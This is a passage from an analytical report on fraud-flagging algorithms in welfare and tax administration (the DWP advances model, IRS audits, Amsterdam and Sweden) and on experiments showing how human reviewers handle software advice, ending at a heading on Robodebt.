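When employees approved a flagged request, the claimant waited a median of one day for payment, compared with same-day payment for people whom no fraud control had stopped. This is reassuring about the typical case but shows little about the slowest ones. The median would still be one day if 51% of these claimants had waited a day and 49% had waited two weeks, which is a long time for someone who applied because they had no money. The figure also excludes anyone an employee wrongly refused.

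### A threefold gain over random selection

DWP's main evidence for the model is that its flags are 2.9 times as likely to identify fraud as random selection. That ratio alone cannot tell a claimant, or a minister, how often a flag is right. The answer depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are fraudulent. With a gain of exactly three:

| Fraudulent among random requests | Fraudulent among flagged requests | Genuine among flagged requests | Genuine claimants reviewed per fraud found |
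|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 98.5% | 66 |
| 1% | 3% | 97% | 32 |
| 5% | 15% | 85% | 6 |
| 10% | 30% | 70% | 2 |

DWP has not published the base rate or the share of flags that end in refusal. Its permanent secretary at the time, Sir Peter Schofield, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in December 2025 that the department had no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests, and so could not give precise statistics. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) reproduces the passage. Yet calculating a ratio of 2.9 requires a fraud rate for the random sample. That sample may be too small to give a rate the department would defend in public, in which case the 2.9 is uncertain too. For example, if a random sample of 1,000 requests contained 10 frauds and the rate among flagged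 requests was 3%, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 6.

DWP's published payment figures give a rough upper limit on how often the flag is right. DWP paid £0.8 billion in advances in 2024-25 and estimates that fraud and error accounted for between £0 and £60 million of this, or at most 7.5%. If fraudulent requests are for typical amounts and are about as common among all requests as among those paid, no more than about 22% of flags are right, and the rest fall on genuine claimants. This limit could be too low, because the estimate covers only money that was paid, and other controls may have stopped more fraud.

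The annex to the department's assessment describes a control group that mixes random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". The model's gain of 2.9 over this group makes sense only if the department took the same fraction of each category, say one request in 50, so that the control group resembles requests as a whole. If half the control group were requests the model had flagged as high-risk, the model could do at most twice as well as the control group.

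On that reading, the share of all fraud that the model catches is 2.9 times the share of requests it flags. If it flags 2% of requests, it catches 5.8% of the fraud, and the other 94.2% goes through unless another control stops it. If it flags 10%, it catches 29%. Outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures because DWP withholds how widely it uses the model, saying that disclosure could help criminals.

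The base rate also determines whether the reviews are worth their cost. DWP told the committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that employees then refused. That is at most £714 per refusal. If 30% of flags end in refusal, the average review saves up to £214. If 3% do, it saves up to £21, and a careful check of someone's identity and circumstances could easily cost more than that.

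### When a refusal counts as a correct flag

DWP counts a flag as correct if an employee refused the advance. A wrong refusal therefore improves the model's measured accuracy.

When fraud is rare, reviewers' mistakes can greatly inflate the number of flags recorded as correct. Suppose 30 of 1,000 flagged requests are fraudulent, and reviewers wrongly decide 5% of both the fraudulent and the genuine requests. They refuse about 28 of the 30 fraudulent requests and 49 of the 970 genuine ones. If the department counts every refusal as a correct flag, it records 77 correct flags, though nearly two-thirds of them are genuine requests.

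Errors of this kind can make the model look either less or more useful than it is. Mistakes that fall evenly on everyone make it look less useful. In a control group of 1,000 with 10 frauds, the same reviewers would refuse about 59 requests, so the measured gain would be 1.3 instead of 3. If reviewers are harsher towards the kinds of claimant that the model flags, such as people with little documentation, the gain looks larger than it is. Hiding the score does not prevent this, because the reviewers are reacting to the claim itself.

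A model trained on past refusals also learns any bias in them. When employees with the same habits then refuse the same group again, those refusals are counted as successes. Blind second decisions on a random sample of refused requests would avoid this circularity, as they would for Canadian visa refusals. The department could also count how many people it refused as fraudsters and later accepted as genuine Universal Credit claimants, but it has published neither this count nor results from blind second decisions.

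### Disparities by age, nationality and household

The department analysed the model's fairness in February 2024, and the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the results under freedom of information law. The results showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In its annual report, the department had said only that the results raised no "immediate concerns" of discrimination.

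In July 2025, DWP published a fuller analysis of requests from April 2024 to March 2025. For each group, it calculated how likely the model was to flag a request and how likely an employee was to refuse a flagged one, both relative to a comparison group. The comparison groups were people aged 35 to 44, UK nationals, single claimants and people who reported no illness. The last column below is the product of the two published ratios, which is the relative likelihood that a request was flagged and then refused.

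| Group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood of refusal once flagged | Likelihood of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Aged 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.33 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Couples | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| People who reported an illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

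All of these differences are statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals, though DWP did not test the last column. The figure of 49.24 concerns only 0.1% of the requests. People over 65 can normally get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after a transfer from tax credits. The model was probably trained on very few of their cases, and under decision theory that novelty is a separate reason to send them to a person.

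The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but flags on the older group were little more than half as likely to end in refusal. For example, if 20% of flags were right in the younger group, fewer than 12% would be right in the older one. DWP accepted that for the older age groups the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it.

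The department considers a result fair if a group's ratios for flags and for refusals per flag fall on the same side of 1. It rated the results for couples and for people who reported an illness as good because both groups had fewer flags and fewer refusals per flag. This test is too lenient, because a flag on a couple was only 24% as likely to be right as a flag on a single person. If 20% of flags on single people were right, just under 5% of flags on couples were, and the other flagged couples were genuine. A model whose flags were equally reliable for everyone would have flagged far fewer couples.

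The test has the opposite fault for nationality. DWP treats the result for non-UK nationals as inconsistent because they had more flags but not more refusals per flag. We would expect equal refusal rates if the flags were equally reliable for both groups. But equal rates do not prove that they were, because a flag counts as "correct" whenever the claim is refused, and employees may have been too quick to refuse non-UK nationals. Either way, genuine claimants who were non-UK nationals went through an unnecessary review more than twice as often as genuine British claimants.

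The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in the UK, closed an enquiry into the model in August 2026 after officials showed it confidential material. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA said it was satisfied that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model. This rules out one cause of the disparity, but other details that correlate with nationality, such as a short work history in Britain, could still produce it.

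Critics have sometimes overstated the findings. The Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* lists people with disabilities among those the system discriminated against. In the 2025 data, people who reported an illness were much less likely to be flagged. However, illness is not the same as disability, and the flags on people who reported one were less reliable.

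Age is the only protected characteristic DWP has been able to test. The department asks claimants optional questions about others, such as ethnicity and disability, but analyses the answers only if at least 70% of people respond, and too few of the flagged claimants did. Amnesty International told Parliament that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination, while using this as an excuse. The 70% rule is a poor reason to stop looking, though it is sensible for routine statistics, where low response can distort the results. American researchers have estimated racial disparities in tax audits without any answers about race.

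### The case for keeping the model

DWP concluded in 2025 that it was "reasonable and proportionate" to continue. It argued that it could not leave advances open to fraud, and that demanding full evidence from everyone would burden all claimants, whereas a selective check spares most of them. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If 1% of requests are fraudulent, reviewers would have to examine 10,000 random requests to find 100 frauds, but only about 3,450 flagged ones. Nearly all of the 6,550 people spared would be genuine.

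Random selection is a weak baseline, though. No department would choose it as a fraud control, and a few simple rules written by experienced staff might do as well as the model or better. DWP has not published the relevant comparison, which is between the model and the controls the department already operates alongside it.

Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that the savings raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate. They amount to less than £1.7 million a year, and DWP did not say whether that exceeded the cost of building and running the model. DWP says the model helped cut advances fraud by more than half, but Schofield attributed most of the fall to the department's controls as a whole. Some of the fall could be due to deterrence, if organised fraudsters stopped applying when their requests began to fail. Refusal counts would measure neither that benefit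 nor the harm to honest people who gave up after a refusal.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants the government to halt any tool whose bias it cannot explain. The group's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* reports that the model scores almost a million advance claims a year. For most people a flag leads to a day's delay rather than a long suspension, so publishing the missing rates and correcting the model for older claimants and couples seems a more proportionate first step than a halt. The most useful disclosure would be the model's effect on legitimate claims, but PublicTechnology's *Parliament pushes DWP for info on impact of AI on benefit claims* reports that the department disagreed with a Public Accounts Committee recommendation to release those details.

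Officials promised to detail the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment" during 2026. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July and published by the committee on 3 September, concerns this assessment. To judge the retrained model, a reader would need the refusal rates for flagged and random requests as plain percentages, the size of each sample, and an updated version of the table above.

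DWP is also testing machine learning in a much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, to choose which Universal Credit awards already in payment employees should re-examine. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab that only 21% of these reviews identify a payment error. DWP responds that the reviews have saved £1.7 billion. It expects to review more than two million people by the end of the decade, and at the present rate nearly 1.6 million of those reviews would find no error. Better selection could reduce that number, so the case for a model is stronger here than for advances, provided that DWP keeps a random group to test it.

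### Race and tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers their race or use it to select returns for audit. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The study used IRS records of about 148 million returns, mainly for the 2014 tax year.

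The researchers estimated race by combining each person's first name, surname and neighbourhood with public statistics. Suppose 40% of the people in a neighbourhood are Black, and a taxpayer there has a surname twice as common among Black people as among others. The odds that the taxpayer is Black rise from 40:60 to 80:60, a probability of 57%. The first name adjusts the figure again. The researchers then made two estimates of the gap, one using the probabilities as weights and the other using them in a regression, rather than sorting people into groups. They showed that under stated conditions the true gap lies between the two estimates. They also checked the method on taxpayers in North Carolina, where voter registration records include self-reported race.

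The range from 2.9 to 4.7 is wide, but even 2.9 is a large disparity. Much of the disparity came from the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers. Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims for this credit but received 43% of the audits. The agency conducts most of these audits by post and can withdraw the credit if a taxpayer does not reply with enough evidence. An unanswered letter may therefore count as an error found, much as a refusal does at DWP.

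The researchers then asked which selection rules would produce such a gap. They needed to know the correct tax for people the IRS would not normally have audited, so they used data from the agency's research programme, which audits randomly chosen returns in detail. With the results of these audits, they could train alternative models and see whom each would select.

Racial disparities in audit selection depended heavily on the model's objective. If one claim has a 90% chance of a $500 error and another has a 50% chance of a $4,000 error, an agency that wants few fruitless audits would pick the first, while one that wants to find the most unpaid tax would pick the second, which has an expected value of $2,000 against $450. Models that minimised fruitless audits tended to select Black taxpayers more often, as did models designed to detect only wrongly claimed credits and not other underreported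 tax. Models that maximised the unpaid tax they detected did not select Black taxpayers at higher rates.

The larger errors were more common in returns with business income, which take longer to audit and need more experienced staff. A preference for cheap audits therefore also contributed to the gap. Critics of a benefits agency usually ask what share of its flags prove correct. Publishing that share is useful, but an agency that tries to maximise it may concentrate on small, easily proved errors by poor people.

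In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's own initial work supported the finding that it audited Black taxpayers more often. In September he announced that the agency would substantially reduce postal audits of the earned income tax credit and several similar credits from the 2024 fiscal year, and would change how it selected returns. Reducing audits affects fewer people but does not by itself narrow the gap among those the agency still audits. Only repeating the study on later returns could show whether that gap had narrowed.

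### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to make its Smart Check model fair from the start. The model scored applications for social assistance and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. After the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the city took more precautions than most. It chose a type of model that let staff see how it reached a score, used 15 characteristics of each applicant, and left out nationality and gender. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project using the city's own documents and data.

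The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so, as is usual with such data, there were no results for people who had not been investigated. In the city's test, the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others.

The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data, giving some past cases more influence and others less, until background no longer predicted the recorded outcome. The disparity largely disappeared on the test data. The city then ran the model on real applications for three months in 2023, and a bias appeared in the other direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The model was also no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

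The pilot is better evidence for testing on live cases than for the claim, sometimes drawn from it, that fair welfare algorithms are impossible. One pilot cannot prove that claim, and a few months of applications leave room for chance, especially once analysts divide them into groups. But a correction that works on old investigations may fail on current applicants, who are a different population from the people whom caseworkers once found suspicious. Amsterdam learned this before the model had spent years determining who would be investigated, and stopping was easier because the city had decided in advance what would count as failure.

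### Sweden's parental benefit model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used machine learning to choose which parents to investigate over a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. It refused to give journalists the details of the model. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet instead obtained data from an inspectorate that had audited the system, and published their analysis as *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* (2024).

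The data covered about 6,000 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had flagged about 5,000 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,000 or so at random. With data on the flagged people alone, the journalists could not have told whether a group appeared often because its members made more mistakes or because the model singled them out. The random sample showed how common mistakes were in each group, and therefore how many people in each group had correct claims. This let the journalists estimate how often the model flagged people who had done nothing wrong.

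An audit of the benefits agency's model found that it disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a university degree. The disparity remained among those whose claims were correct. The inspectorate had already concluded in 2018 that the model as then designed did not meet the standard of equal treatment. The agency disputed the analysis. It maintained that the system was lawful and that anyone entitled to the benefit would receive it, whether flagged or not.

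Under that defence, a flag is harmless if the money arrives in the end. But a flag had heavier consequences in Sweden than for a British advance, because it could send a parent's case to fraud investigators, who may examine social media accounts, request information from schools and banks, and question neighbours. A median delay of one day would not measure these intrusions, so a rate of mistaken flags that is tolerable in one system can be unacceptable in the other.

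## Experiments: how reviewers decide flagged cases

The outcome of a flagged case depends on the official who reviews it. The calculations in the theory section used a constant error rate for this official, whatever the software displayed. Experimenters have tested whether that rate is constant by giving some people a score, a recommendation or a notice that the software has declined to decide, then comparing their decisions with those of people who were given none of these.

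How often people agree with software is a poor measure of how well they supervise it. Suppose software gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and an official overrides it ten times, for an agreement rate of 90%. If the official overrides the ten mistakes, all 100 cases are decided correctly, but if the official overrides ten right answers instead, only 80 are.

Besides automation bias, researchers look for two other tendencies. Algorithm aversion means ignoring software after seeing it make mistakes, even when its advice is better than one's own judgement. Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype.

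### Advice that people already agree with

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of their performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. The 605 people in the first experiment were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The same was true of the 904 in the second, but they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

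The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They gave the algorithm no special trust either, and this time they did not show selective adherence. The researchers suggested that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, then recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the earlier participants in other ways.

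These results are less reassuring than they seem, because the experiment compared the algorithm's advice with an expert's. If 40% of participants had accepted a wrong prediction whether it came from the algorithm or the expert, the experiment would have shown no automation bias, but wrong predictions would still have harmed many teachers.

In a related experiment, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023, *'Just like I thought'*) showed Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts where crime will occur. They found that officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Such officers can reject faulty advice that seems wrong to them, but they are unlikely to catch an error that fits their intuition. If a model has learned officials' biases from past decisions, an officer may therefore take its flag as independent confirmation.

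### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human resources and banking professionals would correct a discriminatory system. The participants did not work in government, but the researchers knew how well every applicant had performed, which is an advantage over most studies of casework. To create the pool of applicants, they first paid 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers and to play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money.

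The researchers trained two kinds of model on the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones did not. Then 1,411 professionals each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

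The professionals made little use of either model. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following the advice every time. They were no more likely to follow the fair models than the discriminatory ones.

The advice nevertheless changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model it turned into a preference for men. The generic models also disadvantaged Italian applicants. A weak influence can have this effect if it always pushes in the same direction. For example, if unaided professionals chose the woman in 520 of 1,000 mixed pairs, advice that switched only 50 of those choices to the man would reduce the number of women chosen to 470.

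The participants' own preferences mattered as much with advice as without it. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports this for people in the participants' position, who saw a grade and six facts about a stranger. They could not open a file or phone anyone, so they had little chance of finding out that a particular grade was wrong.

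### A scoring fault at a child-protection hotline

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania accidentally provided a test with real decisions. Workers at its child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, the screen marks an investigation as mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

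For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the facts used to calculate the score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports, before and after the tool | about 45% |
| Correct score in the mandatory range, before the tool | 58% |
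| Correct score in the mandatory range, after the tool | 71% |
| Marked as mandatory on the screen | 66% |
| Marked as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Other reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | around 30% |

Workers paid attention to the tool, since they investigated more of the highest-risk reports after they began using it, but they did not always follow it. When the displayed score was too low, they investigated about twice as many reports as they did among others with similar displayed scores. They seem to have chosen well, because more than half of the investigated families in that group went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15.

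Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers clearly corrected these scores only at the top of the scale, and even there, workers investigated 57% of the families whom the software had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation. The equivalent error in a benefits office is flagging an honest claimant.

Which errors officials correct may depend on which they fear more. A child-protection worker who ignores a real danger may be blamed for a child's death. De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a study of judges in Maryland, who received sentencing recommendations that sometimes contained human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. If this explanation is right, a fraud team whose managers count only missed frauds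 will be slow to clear people the software wrongly flags.

The workers may have overridden the tool simply because they ignored its score. They heard the call and could look up the correct family history, so even if they ignored the displayed score, their decisions would have matched the correct one better. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which the county's screeners had little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. The rise from 58% to 71% suggests that they did not ignore it completely, though some of that rise could come from the need for a supervisor's approval.

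It is also uncertain whether the workers were more accurate than the tool. A re-analysis, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022), confirmed that the tool alone would have produced larger racial disparities than the workers who used it. But the tool was ahead on accuracy by 4.5% under one method, and the workers were ahead by 2% under another. The researchers withdrew any firm conclusion about which was more accurate.

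### A randomised trial with real families

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports stronger evidence from a randomized trial of a similar score in another American county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and decided within minutes whether to investigate each one. In a sample of 4,681 families, the teams could consult the score only for a randomly selected group. They did so in at least 73% of those decisions.

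The researchers then linked the cases to hospital records. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury than the others. Teams investigated families at the same overall rate with or without the score, but those with it chose better which families to investigate. They didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. The gains came mainly from complex reports, including those about which the teams had expressed uncertainty.

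The teams' written notes suggest this may be because having the family's history condensed into one number let them spend more of their discussion on facts the software lacked, such as who now lived in the home and what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the software would have done alone, but this estimate comes from a model because the law and practical obstacles ruled out a trial of automatic decisions. Their finding that the score reduced investigations of low-risk Black children also needs caution, since Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

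For welfare agencies, the trial shows that a risk score can improve officials' decisions about hard cases. But the officials in the trial discussed cases in teams, and they saw reports of every severity, not just ones chosen by the software. A benefits reviewer who works alone through a queue of flagged claims doesn't see the full range of cases and has no colleagues to debate them with.

### Cases that the software hands over

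Reviewers in an uncertainty-based system would receive the cases that the software declined to decide. Two experiments tested how people respond to such deferrals. Neither involved administrative work, so they are not evidence about error rates in a visa or benefits office.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Software sorted empty pictures from those that contained an animal and deferred the most doubtful 1% or so to people. The researchers recruited 198 participants online and showed each of them 80 deferred pictures. For a quarter of the pictures, participants learned only that the software had deferred. For another quarter they saw only its prediction, for another they saw both, and for the rest they saw neither.

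Participants were more accurate when they knew that the software had deferred and less accurate when they saw its prediction, so the best message was a notice of the deferral alone. The notice may have helped because people look harder when they know a picture is difficult. The harm from the predictions is easier to explain, because the researchers had chosen pictures on which the software was right half the time. Its predictions were no better than chance, and anyone who gave them weight was adding noise to their own judgement.

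In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 hospital doctors diagnosed patients who had acute breathing failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none. Each doctor assessed three patients unaided and then six with software. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the screen hid predictions that were likely to mislead and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

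On the diagnoses that the software mostly got wrong, doctors were right 66% of the time unaided and 56% of the time when they saw its predictions. When the software deferred, they were right 64% of the time. These figures are rough, with margins of error of about ten points either way. Doctors always assessed the unaided patients first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

Hiding the bad predictions nearly restored the doctors' overall accuracy, but it changed the kinds of mistakes they made. Compared with doctors who had no software, they missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more necessary treatments, but gave fewer unnecessary treatments. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was seriously wrong.

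A visa officer might take the same kind of deferral as a sign of trouble and read the file more suspiciously, so the doctors' leaning towards "no disease" can't be used to predict refusals. But officials probably also treat a deferred case differently from the same case with no software involved. An agency could measure the difference by giving the same closed files to two groups of officials and telling only one group that the software had deferred.

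### Why the results conflict

Some of these experiments show people following bad advice, while others show them ignoring good advice. The quality of the advice explains part of the difference, because the same willingness to follow it looks like a weakness when the advice is poor and a strength when it is good. Someone who always copied the software would have been right about 10% of the time on the diagnoses that Jabbour and colleagues chose to hide, and half the time on the Serengeti pictures. The hiring and lending models classified between 84% and 92% of applicants correctly in the researchers' own checks.

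The studies also differ in whether reviewers could get information that the software lacked. Allegheny's workers had the phone call and the family's correct records, while the hiring professionals had only the same few facts as the model. Without extra information, a reviewer can only guess which recommendations are wrong, and will often guess badly. Many benefits reviews fall between these two situations, because the official could phone the claimant but may not have time.

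The kind of question also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias uses tasks where someone could check the answer at the time, such as whether an aircraft system has failed, while research on algorithm aversion mostly uses forecasts, such as how well a student will do. Casework includes both. An official may be too ready to accept a register's answer on a matter of fact, such as whether a claimant has a job today. When the question is a forecast, such as whether a visitor will leave Canada at the end of her stay, an officer may be too ready to prefer a hunch.

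Experimenters measure different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared how people respond to advice from a machine and from a human expert, Jabbour and colleagues compared aided doctors with unaided ones, and Grimon and Mills counted injuries to children. An official could treat software exactly like a human expert and still make worse decisions than without it. Comparing aided officials with unaided ones is therefore most useful to an agency that wants to know whether its review works, but the agency must know the correct answers to do this.

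### Caseloads made up of flagged files

Most experiments last an hour or less and use a mix of cases that the researchers chose, whereas a reviewer may spend years on files that software has selected. Four effects of this difference seem likely, but the evidence for them comes mainly from other fields.

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In a laboratory study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), participants searching cluttered pictures for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The numbers will not transfer to benefit claims, because reading a claim is slower and more deliberate than scanning a picture. If the effect does transfer, reviewers will miss a larger share of the fraud in random control groups, where fraud is rarer than among flagged cases.

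Suppose reviewers miss 30% of the frauds in a random group and 10% of those in a flagged group. Among 1,000 random claims with 10 frauds they find 7, and among 1,000 flagged claims with 100 frauds they find 90. The flags then appear about 13 times as good as random selection, when they are really 10 times as good. DWP mixes the control cases with the flagged ones, which protects against this error because employees who cannot tell the two apart have no reason to expect fewer frauds in either. German officials know which tax returns were selected at random. They check these returns poorly, perhaps partly because they rarely expect to find anything, though a shortage of time could explain it equally well.

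The opposite risk is that officials become too suspicious of flagged cases. An official who knows that every file in the queue was flagged is right to be somewhat warier, since fraud is more common among those files, but would be wrong to count the same evidence twice. Suppose 1% of claims are fraudulent, and a mismatched address appears in 60% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones. A claim with a mismatched address then has a 5.7% chance of being fraudulent. If the software flagged the claim for exactly that reason, the chance is still 5.7% when the official opens it. But an official who starts from 5.7% because of the flag, then treats the mismatch as new evidence, will put the chance at about 27%.

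Giving reasons with each flag would help officials avoid double counting, because they could see which facts the software had already counted. None of the casework experiments described here measured double counting. The British visa ratings are the obvious case where it might have happened.

Fatigue is better documented in medicine, as in the study of radiologists whose accuracy fell during the morning. In casework, software may cause fatigue by removing the easy files. Before automation, an official might handle 20 simple claims at five minutes each and 10 hard ones at 30 minutes each in a 400-minute day. If software takes the simple claims and the manager keeps the target at 30, the official has about 13 minutes for each hard claim instead of 30. Canadian lawyers have complained of two-minute reviews, which suggests that some agencies leave far less time.

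Officials may also lose skill, or never acquire it. Allegheny's workers had learned to interpret records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would catch its errors equally well, but they lack the data to tell. The concern is greater where software removes ordinary cases altogether, since a new official who has not seen many ordinary claims has little idea what one looks like. Giving reviewers some routine files would take time, but the random control group already supplies a few.

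### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Hiding the software's output has the best experimental support, from the studies with Serengeti pictures and with doctors, but the hidden predictions in both were poor. In the child-protection trial, by contrast, teams made better decisions when they could see an informative score. By hiding the score on requests for benefit advances, DWP also denies its employees any help that a good score could give.

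It may be best to show reviewers the output only for some cases. *Should I Stay or Should I Show* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) selects these cases by the value of information, defined as the reviewer's expected loss without the output minus the expected loss with it. If reviewers err on 20% of pension claims without the output and 12% with it, the value is eight percentage points and the agency should show it. If they err on 10% of disability claims without it and 15% with it, the agency should hide it. If the budget is limited, the agency should prioritize the cases with the highest value, as in the queue for reviews.

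To estimate these values, the agency must know the right answer to a case and have different officials decide it with and without the information. The researchers also ran two user studies. Letting their system choose when to show the information worked as well as or better than letting participants choose, depending on the task. However, the results suggest that people may follow advice less when it appears unrequested than when they have asked for it. The child-protection trial might have succeeded partly because teams chose whether to consult the score.

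Another weakness of selectively hiding output is that someone must know when the software is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues selected the bad predictions by hand, using the correct diagnoses. A real system would have to use its own confidence estimates, so it would still display its most confident errors.

Agencies could instead require officials to record a judgement before they see the software's answer. Jabbour and colleagues list measures that slow people down among the proposed remedies for automation bias, but note that these may work only for people with some expertise. An official who has written "refuse" may also be reluctant to change it, and the police experiment suggests that advice agreeing with the official's view will harden it. Even so, the record would help the agency measure what the software adds. For example, an audit might find that officials changed 60 of 1,000 judgements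 after seeing the software's answer, and that 40 of those changes were improvements and 20 were not.

An agency could measure the reviewers' error rate, which the theory requires, by adding test cases with known correct answers to their queue. Airport security does this by inserting images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays that staff examine. A benefits agency could use closed claims that a panel had decided carefully, with names and dates changed. The number of test cases has to be fairly large. An official who gets 5 of 100 wrong could have a true error rate from about 2% to 11%, so the method is better suited to judging an office than an individual.

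Seeded cases could also give officials the feedback that most of them lack. In interviews after the hiring and lending experiment, professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they could not judge their own performance or the software's without knowing how decisions turned out. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. Only 13 volunteers were interviewed, but visa officers have much the same problem because they seldom learn what would have become of an applicant they refused.

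Explanations from the software have had disappointing results. They had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people kept following poor recommendations even after they had been told how the algorithm worked and had used it for several rounds. The hiring professionals saw how each characteristic contributed to a grade and still made little use of the advice. Explanations might still help officials avoid counting a fact twice, but that is a narrower purpose than teaching them when to trust the software.

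Making officials explain their decisions is more promising. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias, though much of that work concerned pilots. Allegheny, however, required a supervisor's approval only for deciding against a mandatory investigation, which makes agreeing with the software the easier choice. An agency that wants independent judgement should ask officials for reasons whether or not they follow the software.

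More time should help, since studies outside casework have linked time pressure to greater reliance on software. But it isn't enough if the file contains nothing that could reveal the error. Nor is it always necessary, because the child-protection teams improved their decisions with only minutes for each. An agency could measure the effect of an extra ten minutes per file by randomly assigning offices different daily targets and having a second official decide a sample of the files again.

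## Public inquiries: debt and fraud systems that failed claimants

Reviewers in the experiments were usually free to reject the software's answer. Official investigations in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands describe agencies where this safeguard failed. Australia's welfare department raised debts that almost nobody had checked. Staff at Michigan's unemployment agency applied the same fixed rules as its computer. Dutch officials examined flagged files without knowing why the software had flagged them.

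### Robodebt and income averaging

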